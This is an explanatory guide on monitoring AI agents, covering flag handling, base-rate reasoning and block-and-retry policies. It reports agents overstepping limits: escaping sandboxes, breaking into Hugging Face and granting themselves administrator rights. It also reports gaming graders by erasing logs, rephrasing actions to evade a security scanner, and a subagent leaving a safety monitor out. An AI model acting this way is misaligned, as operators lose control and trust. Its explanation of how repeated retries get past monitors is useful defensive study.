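# What to do when a monitor flags an AI agent's action

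## Monitors, flags and the choices that follow

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, move data and contact outside systems. Agents now work for long stretches with few people watching, and the companies that build and use them often run a second program, called a monitor, that checks the agent's actions for signs of trouble. When the monitor flags something suspicious, a person or software must choose whether to let the action through, block it, ask somebody, stop the agent, or stop every agent that uses the same model. Most of the available methods come from computer security, which has had alarms and incident teams for decades. Agents add a complication because the organisation trying to stop the activity is usually the one that started it, and it often wants the rest of the work to continue.

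### What a monitor reads

In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on agents that exceed their instructions. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an agent as a system that interacts with an environment, receives information and acts on its own to pursue a specified goal. An agent consists of at least one generative model and scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives the model its tools. Larger agents contain several sub-agents and a program that coordinates them. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of the usual "AI" because a recent executive order requires the term in official communications, as ExecutiveGov noted in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

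To delete a file, for example, a model writes a request to run a command (a tool call), and the scaffolding carries it out. A monitor at that point can read each request, along with the user's instructions and the results of earlier commands. It provides less information about what a command does once it is running, so the agencies recommend monitoring four layers. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists them: the model, the scaffolding or "harness", the computer that hosts the agent, and the network.

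Designers differ on whether the monitor should also read the agent's reasoning, the working notes (or chain of thought) that many models write before they act. OpenAI has monitors that read it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a checking model that sees the user's request and the proposed action but none of the reasoning. According to Backslash Security, a vendor that reviewed the design, this is because the agent could otherwise use its reasoning to persuade the checker to approve something dangerous. But a checker that can't see the reasoning can miss evidence that appears only there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of an agent that was attacking another company's systems, including the sentence "This is arguably unauthorized," which would not have appeared in a list of the agent's commands. Another worry is that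 a monitor might collude with the agent it watches. As a precaution, a reply in the discussion under *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI's description of its own arrangements, mentions running several different monitors, including older models, over every session.

A monitor's flag is only a suspicion, whatever the monitor reads. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that in the first five months of monitoring OpenAI's internal coding agents, the system raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. It covered tens of millions of sessions, so there was fewer than one alert for every ten thousand. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately provoking the agents to test the safeguards. The monitor may well have read those sessions correctly, even though there was no emergency. A flag on acceptable activity is a false positive, and an organisation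 has to decide what to do before it knows whether it has one. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

### Before the action or after it

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a test that fails because it cannot reach a database. While searching the project's folders, the agent finds a password that belongs to a different service and that nobody gave it. The agent writes a command to copy the password into the test's settings, and the monitor flags the command.

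Under synchronous monitoring, the command doesn't run until the monitor has checked it. This causes a short delay, but blocking the command prevents the agent from copying the password. Under asynchronous monitoring, the command runs immediately, and the monitor checks it at the same time or later. By the time the monitor flags the command, the agent has already copied the password. It may also have logged in to the database or saved the settings file to a shared folder that half the company can open. It is too late to block those actions, but the programmer's employer can still stop the agent from going further, trace where the password went, and cancel it. Deleting the copy would not be enough, because someone may have read it.

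Claude Code's auto mode is a synchronous monitor in daily use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that every tool call goes through a classifier that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes documentation that adds actions beyond the scope of the task and actions that seem to follow from hostile content the agent has encountered. Flagging the credential case would depend on the scope criterion, because copying a password from one folder to another destroys nothing and stays inside the user's environment, but the task did not call for it. OpenAI's internal monitor reads sessions after the fact, though SecurityBrief New Zealand noted that a faster version could eventually check actions before they run.

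How early the check has to come depends on what the action can do. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* names three factors: the stakes, how easily someone can reverse the action, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. Payments, deletions and sent messages are among the hardest actions to reverse, while work inside a sandbox, an isolated computer set aside for the agent, is among the easiest. A flag raised after a payment goes through comes too late to prevent the loss, but nearly every response is still open after a late flag in a sandbox, as long as the sandbox has contained the agent's actions.

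Checking every action in advance adds delay, and Partnership on AI notes that monitoring can be as expensive as running the agent. A check before an action can also consider only the steps taken so far. Copying a password, opening a connection and writing a file may each look ordinary even if the whole sequence looks like theft. Partnership on AI therefore recommends checking before actions, during them and across many steps. The later checks help only if someone can act on them in time. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. This is a serious problem for any system in which a late flag only alerts a person.

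### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, ran in sandboxes and without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products. From 8 July, agents got around their isolation, reached the internet and shared findings on an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took credentials and limited internal data.

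Activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an unknown party (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It received an alert about its own network on 19 July, connected it to the attack on 20 July and announced its role on 21 July. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited.

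No flag at OpenAI stopped the attack. The alert of 19 July came six days after the break-in had ended and concerned different activity. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it did not run them on this test. The company estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI made it afterwards and had used the investigation to improve its monitors for this kind of behaviour. Still, a day is a long warning, and even asynchronous monitoring can come early enough when harm takes many steps to build up, as it did here.

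### From one action to a whole model

The responses to a flag differ first in how much activity they stop. Each response in the table stops more than the one above it, and more of what it stops is likely to be harmless.

| Response | What stops | In the credential case |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action | The flagged command | The copy never happens, and the agent looks for another way to fix the test |
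| Ask a human | The command, until someone answers | The programmer decides whether the agent may use the password |
| Pause the session | Everything this agent is doing | The half-finished repair stays as it is while someone reads the log |
| Pause the run or deployment | Every agent in the same training run, test or product | Other programmers' agents stop too |
| Withdraw the model | All use of the model, wherever it runs | The developer takes the model out of service |

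Systems often combine blocking with asking. When an action is blocked in Claude Code, the agent tries an alternative, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the system goes back to asking the user for approval, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. Claude Code used to ask about every command by default, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. A developer can also use resampling, in which the scaffolding discards a proposed action and makes the model propose another.

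Wider responses make sense when the problem is likely to affect more than one agent. The US agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected agent's run and pausing similar agents, which share its model or task and may be about to do the same thing. A monitor that has failed raises no flags, which looks like good behaviour. The agencies also recommend shutdown rules for when a monitor breaks down or an agent tampers with it, as The Vanguard USA reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

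Once the July 2026 attack was under way, a narrow response would have achieved little, because agents were posting their discoveries where hundreds of others could find them. OpenAI's response widened over six days. After the alert on 19 July, it stopped the ExploitGym runs in progress, and on 20 July it blocked any further runs. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work that used the research model's family and locked away the weights, the files of numbers that make up a model. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model. In August it also paused training of other models.

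Alongside any of these responses, people also have to undo damage and gather evidence. In the credential case, someone has to cancel the password, a compensating action that offsets what nobody can reverse, and someone has to save the session's log before closing it. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Repair can conflict with gathering evidence, since the quickest repair is often to wipe a machine and rebuild it. OpenAI did this in early July with an internal server that agents had taken over. It was fortunate that staff preserved the server's storage first, because the rebuild cleared the agents' message board, which the people in charge of the response did not yet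 know about.

### Control incidents and near-misses

A monitor can correctly flag a trivial action, so organisations need a threshold for what counts as an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls and measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an occurrence that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

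"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. For example, the agencies count actions as instructed if they result from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a file or web page and the agent treats it as an order, or from a hidden backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model. They therefore do not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

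In the credential case, nobody told the agent to leave other services' passwords alone, but an implicit limit is enough. If the agent copied the password and logged in with it, the event is probably a control incident, provided it is "significant". The agencies give no scale for that word; they leave severity scores to future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria. If a synchronous monitor blocked the copy, the event is at most a near-miss. If the programmer had written "use any password you find", it would be neither. If an attacker had planted that instruction in the project's files, it would be a security problem of another kind. The command would look the same in all four versions, and somebody should cancel the password in every version except the one where the programmer allowed its use.

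A control incident, in which an AI system is the source, also differs from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its data is the target. The break-in at Hugging Face was both. An agent could cause a control incident without any hacking, for example by moving machinery or making a payment without authority.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of attackers a blind spot for the organisations harmed. He has a point, because those organisations suffer the same loss whether or not an attacker directed the agent. But the agencies' narrower definition isolates the cases in which the agent itself departed from its task, and those call for changes to the model and its controls that a planted instruction might not. The exclusion therefore does little harm in a register of incidents,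 but it would be a mistake to use it to decide which flags deserve a response, because the person on call when a flag arrives seldom knows who, if anyone, told the agent to take the action.

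## How much a flag should be believed

When serious misbehaviour is rare, most flags will be false even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions, and the agent seriously misbehaves in 10 of them. The monitor flags 90% of those 10 sessions and 0.1% of the rest. That produces 9 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so any given flag has about a 0.9% chance of being correct.

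### Why an accurate monitor raises mostly false flags

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a flagged case is real:

P(real | flag) = P(real) × P(flag | real) / [P(real) × P(flag | real) + P(not real) × P(flag | not real)]

The vertical bar means "given". With the numbers above, this is (0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001), or about 0.0089. P(real), the share of all sessions that are serious cases, is called the base rate. People who judge a flag by the monitor's accuracy alone ignore the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

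Stefan Axelsson made this argument about software that detects computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, presented at a conference in 1999 and published in a journal in 2000. He imagined a small network that writes 1,000,000 log entries a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, a detector that catches every intrusion can raise false alarms on only about 1 entry in 100,000. If it catches just 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, 58% of the alarms are still real. But if it raises 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection.

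The company with a million sessions faces the same imbalance. Catching all 10 serious cases instead of 9 would raise the chance that a flag is real from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting false flags by 90% would raise it to about 8%. This is a good reason to study false flags closely. Erbacher et al. (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argue that security researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true ones.

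A false-flag rate of 0.1% per session is quite different from 0.1% per action. If a session contains 1,000 actions and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, about 63% of good sessions will contain at least one false flag. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore hard to use unless it's clear whether the figure is per session or per action.

The base rate for agents can depend heavily on the work they are doing, whereas Axelsson assumed that intrusions were rare throughout his network. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July 2026 incident, had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. If one session in 100 went seriously wrong on a test like this, about 90% of the same monitor's flags would be correct, given the same error rates. A responder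 should know what the agent was working on before deciding that a flag is probably a false alarm.

The other way to make a flag more believable is to check again. Suppose a second check is 100 times more likely to fire on a real case than on a false one. After the first monitor's flag, the odds were 9 real cases to 1,000 false ones. If the second check also fires, they rise to 900 to 1,000, a probability of about 47%. For example, the second check might fire on 90% of the real cases and 0.9% of the false ones, leaving about 8 real cases and 9 false ones for someone to look at.

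That factor of 100 has to hold among the sessions that the first monitor has already flagged, which is hard to achieve. A second model that reads the same transcript may well make the same mistakes, so different evidence is more useful. If the flag concerns a copied password, a responder could check the other service's login records or ask the programmer whether they had approved its use.

### How likely is likely enough

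Even after the second check, the flag is slightly more likely to be false than real, but it can still be worth acting on. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but a detector is useless if everyone ignores it. The right threshold for acting depends on how harmful false alarms and missed problems are.

Let p be the probability that the flag is real. Let C be the cost of acting on a false flag, and let L be the loss that acting avoids when the flag is real, minus the cost of the action itself. Acting brings an expected benefit of pL and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. It is worth acting when

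pL > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (C + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, p*.

Blocking a single command is a cheap response. Blocking one by mistake might waste $5 of a programmer's time, while blocking a harmful one might avoid a $50,000 loss. Blocking is therefore worthwhile when the chance that the command is harmful exceeds 5 / 50,005, or about 0.01%. The first flag, at 0.9%, is far above that threshold. If the company blocked the commands behind all 1,009 flags, it would waste about $5,000 and avoid losses of $450,000.

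A weak flag can justify blocking a command without justifying a pause of the company's whole fleet of agents. Suppose an unnecessary pause costs $500,000 and a necessary one avoids $1,000,000 in losses. Pausing is then worth it only if the probability that it's necessary exceeds 500,000 / 1,500,000, or 33%. Pausing the fleet for every first flag would waste $500 million to avoid $9 million in losses. The second check raises the probability to 47%, which makes pausing worth it, with an expected gain of about $210,000.

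These dollar figures are illustrative, and L is especially hard to estimate for events that have seldom or never happened. If a necessary pause avoided $100 million in losses instead of $1 million, its threshold would drop to 0.5%, and the first flag alone would justify it. Two people who find a flag equally believable may therefore disagree about a pause because they differ on how bad a real case could get.

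OpenAI received a correct alert two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. On 27 June 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool detected an agent scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using an internal server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They had already confirmed the activity, so a more accurate monitor would not have helped. In hindsight, they underestimated what the activity could lead to, but this was harder to see at the time because the test asked agents to hack.

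The formula also leaves out time. Suppose a flag has a 47% chance of being real, and a responder could settle the question with a 30-minute check. Pausing the fleet immediately has an expected cost of about $263,000, because the pause may turn out to be unnecessary. If the responder checks first and the flag is real, the harm continues for half an hour. If that harm costs $10,000 a minute, the expected cost of waiting is 47% of $300,000, or about $142,000, so it is better to check first. Above roughly $18,500 a minute, it is better to pause first and check afterwards.

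*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for this kind of problem, and OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing its most severe alerts is a simple rule of the same type. A responder can often avoid choosing between acting now and waiting for more evidence by stopping only the flagged session during the check. This disrupts little work if the flag is false, and if the flag is real, it keeps the harm from that session from growing while the responder looks for the evidence needed to justify a wider pause. This approach works less well when other agents may already be doing the same thing.

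### What a correct flag can mean

Even when the agent did what the monitor reported, the reason may be harmless. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, warns that a flag does not prove that the agent acted against its instructions. A correct flag has at least five possible explanations, which call for different responses. The table applies them to the coding agent that copied another service's password while trying to fix a test.

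| Explanation | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The programmer wrote "use the test account", and the agent took this to cover any account it found | Clarify the instruction, reverse the step and let the agent continue |
| Excess zeal | The agent recognised that the password belonged elsewhere and used it because nothing else would repair the test | Narrow the agent's permissions and give it an acceptable way to report that it is stuck |
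| Cheating on a task | The agent used the password to make the test report a pass without repairing anything | Discard the result, fix the scoring and look for the same trick in other sessions |
| Planted instruction | An attacker's text in a project file told the agent to copy the password | Isolate the file, find every agent that read it and call the security team |
| Settled aim against the operator | The agent copied the password to keep access for later use against the operator's wishes | Stop other agents that use the model, cut off their access and investigate before any of them resumes |

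The first explanation is mostly a problem of communication, and the programmer can often settle it by rereading the instruction. Excess zeal is harder to fix because the agent understood the task. OpenAI's technical report describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a website that offered no way to set one. Without approval, the agent gave itself full administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. A clearer instruction might not have prevented this, since the task was impossible by the approved route. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

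In another training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It cheated by breaking into the place where the original was stored and copying it, and it received a high score. Cheating is common enough to complicate ordinary testing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

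OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face mainly to cheating, though an outside observer could easily think the agents had a fixed hostile goal. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers illegitimately, but they believed that the scorer also checked how they had found them, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, and the later hacking did not improve their scores.

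An agent that conceals its actions may be trying to get a better score from a grader rather than to hide something from its operator. OpenAI found that some models had tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs. These attempts were aimed at the automated grader, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. Disabling a monitor that plays no part in the scoring would be stronger evidence of an aim beyond the task, because an agent that only wants a better score has less reason to do it.

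Some cases don't fit neatly into one row of the table. During the July attack, one agent hesitated because its target lay outside the assigned task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Although no human attacker had planted the message, the response is much the same as for a planted instruction, which is to find the message, remove it and identify the other agents that read it.

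METR had documented 44 incidents across major developers by May 2026, including some in which agents escaped sandboxes, fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants investigators to establish the motives behind the worst incidents, how training produced them, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. The last question helps distinguish an agent that was overzealous about its task from one that had a settled aim of its own. An agent that stops misbehaving as soon as it has a legitimate way to finish the task was probably not pursuing anything else.

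Such an investigation may take weeks, and the first responder can't wait for it. Stopping the session and cancelling the password are sensible first steps under all five explanations, and they prevent further harm while someone works out which one is correct.

The threshold formula can also guide the steps after that. Suppose it would cost $5,000 to review the model's other recent sessions, and finding a settled aim early would avoid a loss of $1,000,000. The review is worth doing if the chance of a settled aim is above 0.5%. An investigator who puts that chance at 1% should therefore pay for the review, even though 1% is far too low to justify the $500,000 pause.

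### When the monitor raises no flag

In the example of a million sessions, 998,991 pass without a flag, and one of them is a serious case that the monitor missed. An unflagged session is therefore 99.9999% likely to be fine. This figure is high mainly because serious cases are rare. A session picked at random is already 99.999% likely to be fine, and so is an unflagged session under a monitor that never raises a flag. Axelsson found the same for intrusion detection. When intrusions are rare, the probability that a system with no alarms is safe stays close to 1, almost regardless of how many intrusions the detector catches.

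The monitor's catch rate matters much more when reviewers already have some reason to suspect an agent. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the agent has sabotaged its work. If the monitor would catch 90% of such sabotage, the absence of a flag reduces that chance to about 1%. If the agent hides its actions well and the monitor would catch only 20%, the chance falls to about 8%. If the monitor was not running, the chance stays at 10%.

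Nobody can measure the catch rate directly in ordinary use, because that would require counting the cases everyone missed. One substitute is to check whether the monitor flags cases that people found in other ways. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. This is encouraging, but the cases employees notice are probably easier to detect than the ones they don't.

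A monitor also catches nothing in sessions it doesn't read. Before July 2026, OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning in many of its main training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. It believes its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning of the attack. The lack of alerts from reasoning monitors during those evaluations was therefore no evidence about how the agents were behaving. The company now requires these monitors in all training and evaluation where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

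An outside estimate of OpenAI's coverage followed in October, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had each placed a researcher at the company for three weeks from 21 July. The two researchers had access to OpenAI's code and the monitor's configuration, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They mainly wanted to estimate how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and to find out whether agents could disable or subvert the system.

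CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that roughly 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, adds that this range covers traffic through the Responses API, an interface that programs use to call OpenAI's models, and is substantially uncertain in both directions. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the estimates describe the system up to and including 21 July, and that OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise.

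A monitor that catches 90% of the serious cases it reads would catch about 68% of all serious cases if it covers 75% of traffic, and about 85% if it covers 94%. Both figures assume that serious cases are as common in the monitored traffic as in the rest. That was not true in July 2026, when the worst behaviour happened in evaluations that the reasoning monitors didn't cover. The assumption would also fail if an agent could choose to work unmonitored. The two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

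OpenAI's misalignment monitoring covers requests made through its Responses API but not through its Chat Completions interface, where only its other safety checks apply, according to the company's guide. A developer whose agent uses Chat Completions will therefore receive no misalignment alerts from this system, however the agent behaves.

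## Blocking the action and letting the agent try again

A block prevents one proposed action from running, whereas a pause stops the whole session until someone decides whether to resume it. After a block, the agent may propose something else within seconds, so a mistaken block causes little disruption. But when the block is correct, the agent can still try to get the same result another way.

### What a block can prevent

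A block works best under synchronous monitoring, because it stops the command before it runs and leaves nothing to repair. Under asynchronous monitoring, the flagged command has usually already run. When an OpenAI agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot in September 2026, the monitor detected it about 15 minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. By then, a block could no longer prevent the contact, but it could still stop the agent's next actions.

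OpenAI's misalignment monitoring for developers is asynchronous, so it can refuse only the conversation's next request to the model, not the action that caused the flag. This is closer to ending a session than to blocking an action. The model runs on OpenAI's computers, but the developer's own application often carries out the tool calls, so commands the application has already received may still run after the agent is cut off from the model.

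### When OpenAI stops a conversation

OpenAI can automatically stop a conversation in its Responses API only if the developer's application uses saved reasoning, a continuous connection called a WebSocket, or OpenAI's method of condensing long histories. These let the system recognise a later request as part of the same conversation. If the application uses none of them, OpenAI still monitors the requests and can alert the developer, but it doesn't stop the conversation.

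When the system refuses a request before the reply begins, the application receives HTTP error 403, the web's standard code for "forbidden", with the specific code misalignment_policy_violation. The application should look for that code, since the wording of the message may vary. It also has to handle errors that arrive halfway through a reply. OpenAI then asks developers to do three things:

1. Stop sending out further actions for that conversation, and do not automatically retry the blocked workflow.
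2. Keep the request and response identifiers, the tool calls and the application's own records, within the organisation's rules on data.
3. Show the available error information to the user or operator responsible, who should compare the agent's actions with the intended work and review any changes it has already made.

The instruction about retries is easy to overlook because ordinary software often retries failed requests. Automatically retrying a blocked action could give the agent another chance at it before anyone has looked at the first attempt.

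The API has no general way to resume a stopped conversation, but ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex sometimes allow it. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that users can sometimes continue a paused chat after reading the findings, but can't continue one that the system has ended. Chats may end on mobile, or when a customer's settings prevent OpenAI from retaining data, because OpenAI can't provide a detailed explanation in those cases. If a user continues a paused chat, the monitor stays on and can pause it again. A user who can't tell whether continuing is appropriate should leave the task stopped.

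OpenAI warns that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. An alert marked "request_paused" means only that OpenAI registered the block, and the agent may still be working. In the credential case, the programmer has to check the application's own records to find out whether the agent had already copied the password.

### What the agent can do after a refusal

The simplest response to a block is to end the task. This prevents further attempts, but it also means that one false positive can end a harmless task. Anthropic tested Claude Code's classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If those errors are independent, a session with 500 harmless calls has an 87% chance of at least one false block. Ending the session at each block would cut short most sessions of that length, so Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent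 and lets it continue.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar synchronous check in Codex, in which a separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. This document and Anthropic's *Permission modes* describe how the two products handle a refusal.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | A reason, usually the name of the rule it broke | The reviewer's reasons, and an instruction not to seek the same outcome by a workaround |
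| What it may do next | Look for a safer way or ask the user | Continue only with a "materially safer alternative", or stop and ask |
| Limit on refusals | After 3 in a row or 20 in total, the user has to approve actions again | After 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, Codex interrupts the agent's current turn |
| How the user can overrule a block | Approve the action from a list, or authorise it specifically in a message | Approve one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again and may still refuse |

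The products differ most when no user is present. Anthropic originally said that Claude Code would end an unattended run that reached the limit. According to the current documentation, if the run has no way to ask for approval, the refused action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. The limit then blocks only actions that the classifier would refuse anyway. This is weak protection for the sessions that people watch least, so an organisation that runs them should set its own limit.

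Giving a reason with the refusal seems to help. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests guardrails for agents that use tools, compared a bare denial with one that explained what was missing, such as a confirmation from the user. Across five models, explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Often an agent only needed to stop repeating the same call. Without an explanation, one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions. With explanations, agents met the requirement and made the call again for 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Overall task success rose by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

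*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher recovery rate from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. In more than half of cases, the agent continued after a denial and reached an acceptable solution. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of those and asked the user about the other 3. The two recovery rates aren't directly comparable, because this paper counts any acceptable solution, while *LEANGUARD* counts cases where the original call eventually became allowable.

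A person can also allow a narrower version of the action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* separates rules that nothing the user writes can override from rules that the user can override with explicit permission. That permission has to describe the exact action. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, but an instruction to overwrite the history of a named branch does. In the credential case, "do whatever you need to fix the test" should not authorise the agent to use the password. The programmer could instead provide a password for a test database that holds no real data, so the agent can do the task without access to the other service.

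The remaining choice is to ask the agent for another action. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail blocks the refused action and explains why. As in resampling, the agent then proposes another action from the same state, but it can use the explanation to revise its proposal. The number of retries is fixed in advance.

### When trying again becomes a search

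Every extra try is another chance for the monitor to make a mistake. Anthropic also tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. Suppose an agent makes several attempts at the same unauthorised result, each with an independent 17% chance of passing. After n attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is

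1 − 0.83ⁿ

The agent's chance of success is 17% with one attempt, 43% with three, 84% with ten and 98% with twenty. A limit of three refusals in a row therefore leaves a substantial chance of success, and a limit of twenty on its own would give very little protection.

Retries may get past the monitor less often or more often than they would if each attempt were independent. A classifier that recognises the problem in one version of a command will probably recognise it in a similar version, so repeating the command gains little. However, an agent that reads the reason for a refusal can change the feature that caused it. Explaining refusals helps well-behaved agents find an acceptable route, but it can also help other agents find one that only looks acceptable.

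Even without a hostile aim, the main agent is under pressure to do the second kind of search, because its job is to complete the task. Trębacz and colleagues note that this can lead it to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle. They give the approval decision to a separate agent partly for this reason.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, tried to get round a block. During a task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to recover them from the system that ran the evaluation. When a security scanner blocked the first attempt, the model tried to get the same solutions in a way the scanner would not recognise. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

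The model also persisted in a second case. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the public submission. Earlier models had given up at that point, so the sandbox had seemed adequate when it had been tested only against agents that stopped trying.

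One remedy is to write rules about what an action accomplishes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes attaching approval to the capability that an action uses, such as sending information outside the organisation, so that the same rule applies to every tool with that effect. For the coding agent, a rule against using any credential that nobody issued for the task would cover copying the password into the settings file and every other way of logging in with it. But a monitor still has to recognise the effect, which may be hard when several harmless-looking steps produce it together.

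This is why OpenAI added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, or trajectory, for signs that the agent is working around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI had suspended internal access to the long-running model and restored it with this monitor in place. In a test that replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity.

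That result is encouraging but limited. OpenAI published no catch rate, and the set was small and came from failures the company already knew about. One of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out before executing.

A limit on the number of refusals works best alongside a monitor that judges the agent's attempts as a sequence. The limit is easy to enforce and doesn't depend on the monitor understanding the agent's plan, but it treats three refusals of unrelated commands the same as three refused attempts to obtain one password. A monitor that reviews the sequence can distinguish these cases and can act before the agent reaches the limit. It can also use earlier refusals as evidence, because a borderline attempt is more suspicious when the monitor has just blocked two others aimed at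 the same result.

Blocking and retrying has to cover work that an agent hands to other agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent that was told never to disable a safety monitor. It passed the job to a subagent with a looser version of the instruction, and the finished work left the monitor out. OpenAI already required Auto-review for all internal Codex use, and has since specifically told the reviewer to block such attempts. Claude Code's classifier checks the task before a subagent starts, the subagent's actions as it works, and its whole record at the end.

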